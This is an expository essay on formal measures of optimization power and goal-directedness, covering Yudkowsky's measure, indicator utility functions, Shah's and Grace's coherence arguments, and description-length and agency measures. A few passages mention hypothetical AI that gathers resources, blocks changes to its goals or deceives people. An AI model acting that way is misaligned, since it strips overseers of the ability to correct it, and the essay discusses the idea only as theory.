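Reversing the order of the two distributions gives more sensible results. Guaranteeing at least one head scores about a billionth of a bit, and the history indicator scores log₂ *N*, the surprisal. For any all-or-nothing goal achieved with certainty, this version agrees exactly with Yudkowsky's measure. The two differ on graded goals. If each extra head adds the same value, a string with 20 heads scores 4.34 bits on Yudkowsky's measure but only 2.45 on this one, because biasing the coin to land heads two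 times in three is enough to match that total on average.

| Measure | Score for *N* equally likely outcomes | Eight routes | Thirty flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | log₂ *N* bits | 3 | 30 |
| Utility-weighted version | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Altair's ratio, adapted | *N* − 1 | 7 | 1,073,741,823 |
| Gain in standard deviations | √(*N* − 1) | 2.65 | 32,768 |
| Wentworth, success compared with failure | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
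| Garrabrant, default distribution first | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Garrabrant, default distribution second | log₂ *N* bits | 3 | 30 |

The scores range from zero to infinity for the same event. Four of the seven increase with *N* and amount to the improbability of the outcome on some scale, while the other three don't depend on *N*. None of the seven would change if someone had announced the string before the first flip and then produced it on purpose, because the utility function, the default distribution and the result would be the same. Taking account of the size of utilities doesn't help with the indicator, because it has only two utility levels and none of the formulas depends on where they came from.

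### Improbability without steering

An outcome can be very improbable yet take little or no optimization to produce. An example comes from an online discussion of what one can ask a language model to predict. Suppose somebody specifies the weather day by day, with rain on August 14, sun on August 15, rain on August 16 and so on. The full list is very improbable, but each day's weather is ordinary, so a world that fits the list needs little or no optimization.

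Suppose each day is wet or dry with equal probability, independently of the others. Each recorded day then adds one bit to the record's surprisal, so a year of weather that nobody influenced scores 365 bits under its own indicator. Picking the winning ticket in a lottery with a million tickets scores only about 20. Real weather tends to persist, which would lower the weather's score.

The bits are real, but they measure how much someone who didn't know the year's weather would learn from the record. Some record had to occur, and each possible record was equally improbable, so the improbability of the actual one gives no reason to think that anything selected it. Optimization requires an improbably good outcome, but the history indicator defines whatever happened as good, which removes the difference between improbable and improbably good.

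The commenter who proposed the example also gave a less innocent version, in which the listed weather keeps voters at home in key districts so that a particular group of politicians wins. Each day would still be plausible, and the whole list would be about as improbable as before. Suppose a quarter of all possible thirty-day records would put these politicians in office. Any such record scores 2 bits if the goal is their victory, but 30 bits under its own indicator. If somebody had engineered the weather for the election, 2 bits would be the right credit, because the other 28 describe which of the many suitable records occurred, and the engineer had no reason to care about that.

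A high score also doesn't show how the outcome came about. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons. One brings about the best possible world, as judged by whoever presses it, and the other delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, though both are equally easy to press. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. The second seems to take a more powerful optimizer, but the two score the same if their summits are equally improbable under random selection. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort or describe how hard a space is to search.

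That reply is reasonable if the score measures how much optimization took place and something else has already established that there was some. Another commenter on the 2023 post defended it by comparing the score to length. Every object has a length, but nobody would define an object as a thing that has length. In his view, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how far. But the history indicator supplies an ordering that any process will have moved up, so it makes his definition as easy to satisfy as the score is to obtain.

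The same discussion included an example of how easily this can happen by accident. A ball rolls down a hill and ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. One participant wondered whether a utility function could represent these frequencies, then noticed that it would be rather circular to derive the function from the ball's typical behavior and use it to measure how well the ball optimizes. The history indicator is as circular as possible, since it is derived from a single roll.

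Yudkowsky's essay also gives a physical argument against treating exact histories as targets, though he did not direct it at this construction. Suppose a switch decides whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. This is a good trade because people care about the switch and not about the photon.

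Yudkowsky argues that the second law would make optimization impossible without some such division between what matters and what doesn't. An indicator over complete physical histories allows no such division. If the photon leaves in a slightly different direction, the utility is 0, just as it is if the world ends. No process could reliably work toward such a target, because it would have nowhere to put the disorder that its work creates. An observer can still credit any process with having hit such a target by choosing the target after the photon has left.

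## The view that the construction empties the claim to optimize

Whatever a system does, an observer can afterwards choose an indicator function that its behavior maximizes. Some researchers conclude that the statement "this system maximizes a utility function" has no content, because a statement is informative only if something could make it false, and no behavior could make this one false.

The cyclist's policy has to cover 14 combinations of lights, so she could be following any of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, deterministic policies. Suppose an observer considers them all equally likely. If the observer learns that she wants to get as far north as possible, only the policy "always north" remains, and the observer has gained 14 bits of information. Learning only that she maximizes some utility function over histories provides no information, because it rules out none of the policies.

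The claim that a system maximizes some utility function is empty only if any utility function is allowed. A claim that names a particular function, or limits the choice to a narrow class of functions, can be false.

### Shah's argument and the twitching robot

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) used the construction against an argument about advanced AI that begins with *coherence arguments*. These aim to show that anyone who violates expected utility theory will give up things they value for no gain. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. If she starts with an apple, she will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to swap the pear for an apple, which leaves her with an apple again but less money.

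A superintelligent machine presumably wouldn't make mistakes like this that humans could spot, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous, partly because a machine with a goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from changing the goal. It seems to follow that any superintelligent machine is dangerous.

Shah's reply has five steps:

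1. Whatever policy a system follows, the policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function.
2. Knowing only that a system fits the description "expected utility maximizer" therefore rules out no behavior.
3. Some behavior is not goal-directed.
4. So an observer can't infer that a system is goal-directed from the fact that it fits the description.
5. The familiar dangers come from goal-directed systems, or from systems built to maximize an explicit reward, so the observer can't infer those dangers either.

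The indicator function establishes step 1. Step 3 relies on examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition, so a reader could insist that the robot's goal is to twitch exactly as it does. But that usage makes everything goal-directed, including harmless things, so calling something goal-directed would no longer be a reason to think it dangerous.

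Shah's twitching robot is a random number generator connected to motors. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behavior assigns 1 to breaking down at that exact moment. One reader worried that the robot might be dangerous because a broken robot can't twitch, so it might seize resources to keep itself running. That would apply to a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, which Shah's does not.

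Shah also considered the objection that a robot like this isn't intelligent. He thought it could be, because a system might predict the world accurately and know how to change it without any of this knowledge affecting what it did. He agreed that nobody would build such a system, but the argument he was criticizing was supposed to rely only on facts about rationality, not on facts about what people would build.

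The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the usual basis for expected utility theory, constrains behavior very little. It states that if preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms, some assignment of numbers to outcomes represents them. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and Shah pointed out that in a world without chance the axioms reduce to the requirement that preferences be transitive. An observer who sees one history chosen over the others can always meet that requirement by ranking the chosen history first.

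He later described the theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. The cyclist's 64 histories form 2,016 pairs, so listing her choice from each pair takes 2,016 entries. If her preferences are transitive, a ranking with 64 entries is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over these histories, but if she obeys the axioms, 64 numbers determine all her choices among them. The axioms do not restrict which histories get the high numbers.

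Shah argued against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He treated the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed machines as a separate argument, and he did not conclude that advanced AI is safe. He suggested that researchers might try to build systems that can be described as expected utility maximizers but are not goal-directed, and so avoid some of the known problems.

Shah also questioned the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and its designer accidentally gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this slight error is a stubbed toe. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care about their experiences matching reality, which are a small and unusual group.

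One reviewer accepted the mathematics but denied that it refuted Yudkowsky, whom Shah was criticizing. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as arguing that a goal-directed system must be an expected utility maximizer, which makes expected utility the right model for such systems. Shah, the reviewer said, had refuted the converse, that an expected utility maximizer must be goal-directed. Shah answered such complaints by saying that readers came away believing the converse, whether or not anyone had meant to assert it.

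The reviewer is right about the logic, but the claim attributed to Yudkowsky has the same problem. If every system maximizes some utility function, then every goal-directed system does, but so does every system in any other class. The claim becomes interesting only if something restricts the utility functions. The reviewer conceded that the claim is vacuous without further constraints, and saw this as a reason to look for better assumptions.

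The reviewer also objected to giving up on goal-directed AI, because people might need powerful goal-directed systems to defend themselves against dangerous ones. Shah replied that he no longer thought researchers should avoid such systems altogether, if he ever had. By then he also thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, because ordinary deep reinforcement learning looked more promising to him than before.

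### Representing behavior and explaining it

Years before Shah's essay, two participants in an online forum argued about whether the construction shows anything. One of them, the critic who had named it after the Texas sharpshooter, compared it to a theory of physics that labels whatever happens "true" and whatever doesn't happen "false".

The critic also complained that in Dewey's maximizer the original agent makes the decision and the utility label has no effect on it. The other participant defended Dewey, arguing that a machine that assigns utilities to its options and takes the highest is a utility maximizer by definition, and that this one behaves exactly as the original agent does. The participant added that the machine doesn't need to contain the original agent, because any program that computes the same actions would work.

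The defender and the critic were arguing about different claims, and both were right. The defender claimed that for every computable agent there is a utility maximizer that behaves the same way, and Dewey's proof establishes this. The critic claimed that the utility function doesn't explain why the agent behaves as it does. The image of the idle cog is a little unfair, though, because the utilities do affect what the maximizer does. If an engineer built Dewey's maximizer and then changed the function so that a different action scored 1, the machine would take that action. But the utilities don't show that the original agent compares options, which a stone rolling down a hill, for example, does not do.

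An explanation should also let an observer predict something that wasn't already put into it. Suppose the cyclist rides north three times. An observer who concludes that she wants to go north can predict her choices in the 11 cases that never came up. The history indicator predicts none of them, since it leaves 2,048 policies tied for best. The policy indicator predicts them all, but only because whoever wrote it already knew all 14 choices. If a fallen tree blocks the road, an observer who thinks she wants to go north can guess that she will look for a way around it. The policy indicator can't be used to predict this until somebody finds out what she does when a tree blocks the road.

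In a related exchange, another forum member defended utility functions as practical, because helping people get what they want requires modeling them as wanting something. He admitted that some of the functions would look ridiculous, such as a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 p.m. on a particular day. The indicator can't serve even this purpose. If a woman falls and sprains her ankle, her history indicator gives the highest utility to the history in which that happens, so according to this function, catching her would have lowered her utility.

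### Pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that any behavior fits some utility function but denied that this makes coherence arguments irrelevant to how AI systems will behave. She began by restating Shah's case. A creature twitching on the ground might want to make exactly the right twitch in each situation, want the whole universe to unfold exactly as it is unfolding, including the twitches, or be indifferent between all outcomes. The theory of rationality doesn't forbid any of these preferences. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't necessarily been tricked into going around in a circle, because she may have wanted a short trip to Paris.

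One of Grace's two objections was that Shah reasoned about what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI need to know what is probable. Coherence arguments could make some behavior much more likely without ruling anything out.

On its own, this objection doesn't rescue the claim that a system maximizes some utility function. Let *E* be that claim and *B* any behavior. Since *E* is true whatever the behavior is, *P*(*E* | *B*) and *P*(*E*) are both 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

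*P*(*B* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *B*) × *P*(*B*) / *P*(*E*) = *P*(*B*).

Learning *E* does not change the probability of any behavior. To change these probabilities, Grace needs to learn a claim that is false of some systems.

Her other objection was that coherence arguments apply to a system's actual preferences and beliefs together with its behavior, so a system can look coherent to an observer and still be in conflict with itself. She imagined two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a conversation, and the other is stuck arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

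She applied the same idea to an imaginary shopping assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to visit only in the evening. It now pays $6 and has lost the morning classes it paid extra for. If the assistant prefers having money to not having it, but weighs money inconsistently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change, even though an observer can invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases first.

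Grace thought such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. Few systems that corrected their inconsistencies would end up like the twitching robot. If a creature treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to want one exact sequence of red and blue. It will also waste less, and so push harder toward whatever it wants. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans similarly wastes effort, even if none of them tries to sabotage the others.

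Grace was cautious about how strong this pressure toward coherence is, since humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. A page she later wrote for AI Impacts lists what a system needs before the pressure can change it. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the system must see it as a reason to become coherent. It might instead decide that losing money is good, since each trade that led there seemed good. A system without preferences is under no such pressure, although its makers might still change it to suit their own preferences.

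*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) charges that people who cite the theorems behind coherence arguments have misreported what the theorems state. If so, Grace can still point to examples like the fruit trades, but she can't cite a general theorem that avoiding such losses requires maximizing expected utility.

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the claim that a system must care about things because it is intelligent. He agreed that her argument works if one assumes that a system cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly, which means being drawn toward something at least sometimes, and having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence pressure might turn weak goals into strong ones, though neither knew how strong the effect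 would be. They also agreed that a system with no goals might face no pressure to acquire any.

This settles most of their disagreement, but only if we can say what an inner preference is. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who commented on Grace's essay, thought nobody could do this yet. He noted that Grace's tentative definition, in a footnote, still relies on behavior, since it describes a preference as roughly something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. He compared utility to health points in a video game. Players can prove theorems about health points, which are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make no progress.

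Another commenter replied that theorems about health points would still be a great advance if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that they might help with such decisions, but not that they would help anyone understand how a liver works. His criticism of Grace's definition seems right, although the definition isn't completely empty, because it excludes the twitching robot as long as "outcomes" means something coarser than complete histories. If outcomes can be complete histories, an observer can still say that the robot favors whatever it does.

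### Which goals count

Another approach is to consider whether treating the system as a maximizer helps an observer, regardless of what is inside the system. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, granted that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes an indicator function for the actual effects of its behavior. But he argued that if it is a good idea for someone to model a system as an expected utility maximizer, then the system's behavior will seem goal-directed to that person. An observer can model the twitching robot this way but gains nothing by doing so.

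*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about agency, which it defines as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. An observer can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal. The observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

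Abel and colleagues conclude that talk of goals is incomplete, rather than empty, without a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. That principle is one part of what they call a *reference frame*. The other parts specify the system's boundary, which variables determine whether it is the source of its own actions, and which changes in its behavior count as adapting. The same thermostat can be an agent in one frame but not in another.

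They also call the choice of principle arbitrary, which goes further than their examples support. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they discuss the principle of attributing goals to a system when doing so helps explain or predict what it does. They suggest that researchers might formalize this as a rule for selecting frames by predictive power, and leave the comparison of such rules to future work. With such a rule, observers could test their choice of frame against behavior they hadn't yet seen. For example, someone who says that a working thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20° can predict what it will do when a window opens, while saying that a rock is trying to be a rock adds no predictions to those that the physics of rocks already provides.

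## The view that a target must be charged for its description

In 2008, Yudkowsky had already proposed a rule for deciding which goals count, in answer to his own question about the thirty coin flips. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he argues that a message stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the recipient's description of later events by more than the length of the message. Otherwise, there is no benefit in treating the system as an optimizer. He compares this to the minimum message length version of Occam's razor, which counts the length of a theory as part of any message that relies on it.

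To turn this into a formula, suppose a sender wants to report an outcome *x* to someone who knows the baseline. An efficient code for the baseline takes −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits, the surprisal of *x*. The sender could instead use a message with three parts:

1. a description of an ordering
2. the optimization power of *x* under that ordering
3. a statement of which outcome occurred, out of all those that rank at least as high as *x*

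The third part is shorter than the surprisal by exactly the optimization power of *x*. If *x* has 20 bits of optimization power, the outcomes at least as good as *x* have a combined baseline probability of one in 2²⁰. Once the recipient knows that *x* is one of them, each becomes 2²⁰ times as probable and takes 20 fewer bits to report.

The whole message is therefore shorter than the surprisal if the optimization power exceeds the length of the first two parts. The second part is short, since stating a score of about 33 bits takes only about ten bits. Leaving it out gives a simpler formula:

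net score = optimization power of *x* − description length of the ordering

Under the history indicator, the optimization power equals the surprisal, which is the most any ordering can give. But a program that specifies the indicator also has to specify the history, so the net score is

−log₂ *P*(*h*₀) − *K*(*h*₀),

give or take a constant, where *K*(*h*₀) is the description length of the history. Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of its shortest description, calls this quantity the *randomness deficiency* of *h*₀. It is close to zero for a typical draw from the baseline, and large for a history that is much easier to describe than its improbability would suggest. The year of coin-flip weather that scored 365 bits under its own indicator would almost certainly have a net score of about zero.

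### A limit on luck

If an observer chooses the ordering after seeing the outcome, there is no longer a guarantee that chance will rarely produce a high score. Subtracting the length of the ordering's description from the score restores that guarantee.

The proof requires a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can always detect where a program ends. The sum of 2^(−length) over all programs on such a machine is at most 1, which is called the *Kraft inequality*. For example, the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. To see why, suppose we write a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The chance of writing a particular program of *L* bits is 2^(−*L*). The same flips can't produce two different programs, because one would have to be the beginning of the other. The chances therefore add up to at most 1.

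A target here is a set *S* of outcomes that get utility 1, and its description length is *K*(*S*). A gambler could bet on every possible target before the run, staking 2^(−*K*(*S*)) dollars on each. By the Kraft inequality, her stakes would total at most one dollar.

1. At fair odds, a bet on *S* pays the stake divided by *P*(*S*) if the outcome is in *S*, and nothing otherwise.
2. The average payout of a fair bet equals its stake, so her average total payout is at most one dollar.
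3. A winning bet on *S* pays 2^(−*K*(*S*))/*P*(*S*) dollars, which is 2 raised to the power of the net score. If the outcome has a net score of at least *m* bits under any target, she therefore collects at least 2^*m* dollars.
4. *Markov's inequality* states that if a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the chance that it reaches 2^*m* is at most 2^(−*m*). If she collected eight dollars more than one time in eight, for example, her average would exceed one dollar.

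Under the baseline, the chance that at least one target gives a net score of *m* bits or more is therefore at most 2^(−*m*). An observer who waits for the outcome and then picks the highest-scoring target gains no advantage, because the gambler has already bet on every target.

Orderings with more than two levels need a different proof, because the gambler's average can exceed one dollar. For example, when the cyclist's eight routes are ranked without ties, 2 raised to the power of the score averages 2.72. But an ordering that takes *L* bits to describe has at most a 2^(−*m*−*L*) chance of giving a score of *m* + *L* bits. By the Kraft inequality, these chances add up to at most 2^(−*m*) over all orderings.

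### A thousand coin flips

Suppose the baseline is 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and the reference machine is given the number of flips. Every string scores 1,000 bits under its own indicator.

A program can always describe a string by listing it, so the description length is never much more than 1,000 bits. It is rarely much less, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can have such a short description, so more than 99.9 percent have a net score of ten bits or less.

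The string of all heads needs only a short program, such as "print heads every time". If this program takes 30 bits, the net score is 970. A string that looks like noise can also have a high net score if a short program can calculate it, as when heads and tails spell out the first 1,000 binary digits of π.

Under the ordering "more heads is better", a string of 1,000 flips with 600 heads scores 32.8 bits, because a fair coin gives at least 600 heads in about one of every 7.3 billion such strings. If the ordering takes 20 bits to describe, 12.8 bits remain, which guarantees only that a score this high occurs by chance in at most about one of every 7,100 strings. The deduction accounts for the freedom to choose the ordering after seeing the flips. Someone who named it before the first flip could claim the full 32.8 bits.

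The same string also has a net score of about 24 bits under its own indicator, minus the overhead of the program that describes it. The program can encode the number of heads, 600, in about 10 bits and the string's position among all strings with 600 heads in another 966.

| String | Target | Optimization power | Description length | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Exactly this string | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
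| All heads | Exactly this string | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| 600 heads, otherwise irregular | Exactly this string | 1,000 | 976 plus overhead | under 24 |
| 600 heads, otherwise irregular | More heads is better | 32.8 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 500 heads | More heads is better | 0.96 | 20 | −19 |

The 20 and 30 bits are illustrative, since the real figures depend on the machine.

Unlike the earlier measures, the net score can also take account of whether someone announced the string before the first flip. If they did, the machine can take the announcement as input, and "the announced string" takes only a few bits to describe, so producing that string would have a net score of nearly 1,000 bits. The gambler's proof still holds, because she can read the announcement before she bets.

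When nobody has announced a target, the observer has to infer it, which Yudkowsky describes as spending evidence. The observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to work out what it wants, and some to estimate its power. The conclusions should then explain the rest of the evidence, or preferably predict it. An observer who sees 300 heads in the first 500 flips might guess that something favors heads and predict about 300 more in the next 500. Specifying the history indicator's target takes all 1,000 flips, which leaves none to predict.

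### Finding the shortest description

No program can calculate the description length of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a description length of more than a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, and it would be far shorter than a million bits.

An observer can still show that a description length is at most some number by finding a program of that length, but usually can't prove that no shorter program exists. The observer can therefore show that a net score is high, but rarely that it is low. Someone who didn't recognize a string as the digits of π would think its net score was about zero.

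Description length also depends on the reference machine. The lengths on any two machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, but that constant can be large. After the flips, an observer could design a machine with a very short instruction that means "the string that just occurred", and the history indicator would then keep nearly all of its 1,000 bits. This would move the post-hoc choice from the target to the machine. The guarantee holds for any machine, provided nobody chooses it in light of the outcome.

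Even an ordinary programming language makes descriptions too long for very small examples. The cyclist's three-crossing ride has a surprisal of only 6 bits, and almost any goal takes more than that to describe. A ride north through 1,000 crossings would have a surprisal of 1,000 bits if she would otherwise have flipped a coin at each one, and the goal would take no longer to describe.

An observer can avoid description lengths by fixing a list of acceptable goals in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on methods for inferring goals from behavior, and the user can apply it to one utility function or a class of them. If the class has *N* members, subtracting log₂ *N* bits from the optimization power gives the same protection against luck, because the gambler can stake 1/*N* of a dollar on each member. The observer then has to justify the choice of list instead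 of the choice of machine.

### Regularity without a goal

The string of all heads has a net score of 970 bits, but the obvious explanation is a coin with two heads. The score shows that the fair-coin baseline describes the string badly, not that anything was aiming for heads.

Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, one can just say so without claiming that it *wants* to. He thinks describing a system as an optimizer is better than explaining it mechanically when an observer who disturbs the system can't predict its intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome, as a weaker chess player can when watching Kasparov.

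This criterion makes optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could predict their brains as an engineer predicts a machine. Yudkowsky calls the criterion epistemic rather than physical, and it makes more sense as a rule about which description to use. If it decided whether optimization is really there, people would stop optimizing once someone understood them well enough, which would be an odd result.

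Fernandez used a similar argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* to explain why Shah's twitching robot doesn't seem to have a goal. He imagines sending someone a Python program that predicts what the robot will do. One program just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one that the indicator function ranks highest. The second program is longer, but its predictions are no better.

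If the pattern of twitches is complicated, the first program has to be longer too. Fernandez claims that the second will still be longer than the first, as long as the twitching doesn't look goal-directed. A program built on the indicator is longer because it has to contain the pattern to define the utility function, and it also needs the model of the world. The phrase "whatever the robot actually does" makes the function sound simple only because it leaves the pattern out. Fernandez compares such a theory to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

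On his account, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected utility maximizer. His more practical version depends on what works best for a particular observer. Someone could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is usually much quicker to ask what move would help it win.

He admits that both versions are awkward. The practical one depends on the observer's abilities and purposes, and the other depends on the programming language. He takes comfort that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a constant. That helps if one program is much shorter than the other, but if they differ by only a few bits, switching languages could reverse the result.

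Shah replied that he had suggested something similar, but that the practical version proves too much if people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand a laptop best by imagining that it wants things, but they shouldn't conclude that it might take over the world. Another commenter doubted that the definition would help anyone assess a proposed AI design. Finding out whether a maximizer is the best model of the system requires working out how the system behaves and comparing it with various maximizers. Someone who can do that could probably find out directly whether the system will deceive people.

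The same gap between regularity and purpose appears in the literature on intelligent design, the claim that living things show evidence of a designer. In *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014) wanted to quantify the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the same parts lying in a heap. Their measure is an object's surprisal minus its description length given some background knowledge. This has the same form as the net score of a history indicator. *Order, Organization, and Randomness* calls the measure a mathematical hybrid because it combines a probability with a description length. In related work, Ewert and colleagues showed that high values are improbable, as expected from the gambler's proof.

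The mathematics is sound, but an outcome can be improbable under the baseline without being designed. Shallit (2002), reviewing one of Dembski's books on an earlier version of the idea, objected that Dembski's original account of how to infer design had not seriously addressed evolution, which can produce the appearance of design. The objection also applies to the later measure, because a high value is evidence against the chance process that supplied the baseline but doesn't show whether the cause was a designer, natural selection or a simple physical law. This is less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who counts natural selection as an optimizer, but he still needs his extra criterion to exclude the physical law.

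### Scoring a policy instead of an outcome

The policy indicator is harder to exclude than the history indicator, because a policy's description can be much shorter than the behavior it produces. Suppose the cyclist follows "north on green, east on red" through 1,000 crossings. Random turns would have a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching this rule every time, so her ride scores 1,000 bits under the policy indicator. If the rule takes 40 bits to describe, the net score is 960 bits.

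An irregular policy does much worse. With no pattern to exploit, a program has to list what the policy does in every case. For ten crossings, the list covers 2,046 cases and takes 2,046 bits, but a single ride can score only 10 bits for its turns. For 300 crossings, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could store it.

That last point is a problem for the charge, however. Any policy that a real machine follows has a description no longer than the machine's own, so if the machine makes enough choices, its policy indicator's score will exceed the length of the policy's description. Likewise, if a complete description of someone's brain takes *N* bits, the function "do exactly what this brain would do" has a positive net score after sufficiently more than *N* yes-or-no choices.

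Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a measure that avoids this result by changing the baseline. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, compare an agent's policy with other policies drawn at random. The score is

*g* = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's).

This is Yudkowsky's formula with policies in place of outcomes. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the policies from a distribution that favors simple ones. An observer can then measure how much of an agent a system is by subtracting the description length of the utility function from *g*.

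With a simplicity-weighted baseline, the policy indicator no longer gets a high net score:

1. A policy π with a description length of *K*(π) has a baseline probability of about 2^(−*K*(π)), so *g* is at most about *K*(π).
2. The indicator for π can't be much shorter than π, because a short program can recover π from it. Dewey's maximizer does this by looking for the action that keeps the utility at 1.
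3. Subtracting the indicator's description length therefore leaves at most a constant.

The cyclist's rule loses its 960 bits, because a baseline that favors simple policies will often produce a rule as simple as hers.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, develops this into a measure that doesn't require the observer to know the goal. It uses the utility function and prior beliefs that give the policy the highest score after subtracting the description length of both. She slightly prefers a version that replaces the percentile with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy. No computable policy's score exceeds its description length by more than a constant. She interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

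A high score therefore requires a goal that is easy to state but takes a long program to achieve. Winning at chess doesn't meet this requirement, because a short program can play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, if it has enough time. Its policy takes hardly more bits to describe than the rules of chess, so it scores about zero under the goal of winning. More generally, if a program can find the best policy for a goal by searching, then "the best policy for this goal" is a short description of that policy. AIXI still gets an infinite score, but only because no computer can run it.

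The measure needs to count computing time. An exhaustive search of chess would take far too long, and a program that plays well in a few minutes contains a lot that the search does not. Kosoy expects to replace description length with a measure of complexity that accounts for limited computing resources. Until then, her measure excludes the policy indicator but also gives almost no credit to a perfect chess player.

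Kosoy presents her approach as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that an observer can't use Occam's razor to work out what someone wants. They found that the simplest pairs of planner and reward function include degenerate ones, such as the greedy planner with the indicator reward, and that the pairs people would consider reasonable are complicated. They concluded that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about the planner or the reward, and can't get these from observing behavior, however much of it they see.

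Kosoy's measure doesn't contradict this result, because Kosoy looks for a goal that is much shorter than any policy that achieves it equally well, not for the simplest pair. A pair has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy, and the degenerate pairs are already about that short. Preferring goals that are short relative to policies is itself an assumption about what counts as a goal, and it is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann argued an observer would need. The assumption is reasonable and much less specific than a list of things people might want.

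Kosoy doesn't expect this approach to identify a single goal for a rock, since there is no standard way to assign a utility function to one. She hoped for better results with highly agentic policies, and conjectured that if two computable utility functions lead AIXI to follow the same policy, they are equivalent in a certain local sense. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

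## The view that the construction uses the wrong kind of outcome

Penalizing contrived targets for their long descriptions still lets observers use them. A stricter response excludes the history indicator because it ranks the wrong kind of thing. On this view, the preferences that matter are about how things turn out, such as which fruit a trader ends up with and how much money she has left. The history indicator can make any trajectory optimal only because it counts the path, or the act of choosing, as part of the outcome. If outcomes left these out, some behavior would fit no utility function, so the claim that a system maximizes one could be false.

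### A machine that takes the first option

In an example from the online discussion of Dewey's draft, a machine gets one of three menus: A or B, B or C, C or A. It always takes the option listed first, so it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Suppose a utility function on A, B and C made each of these choices uniquely best. Then

*U*(A) > *U*(B), *U*(B) > *U*(C) and *U*(C) > *U*(A),

which would make *U*(A) greater than itself. No such function exists. If ties count as optimal, all three choices can be optimal, but only if A, B and C have the same utility, and then the opposite choices are just as good.

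The difficulty disappears if each outcome records the menu. "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are then different outcomes, so there are six outcomes. A function that gives 1 to the option chosen from each menu and 0 to the other makes every choice uniquely best.

There are eight ways to choose one option from each menu. If the only outcomes are A, B and C, the six rankings without ties each produce a different pattern, and none produces the two that go around in a circle. If outcomes record the menu, each of the eight patterns comes from 90 of the 720 possible rankings. Outcomes that don't record the menu exclude a far larger share of patterns when there are more options. With ten options, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only about one in 9.7 million comes from a ranking of the options.

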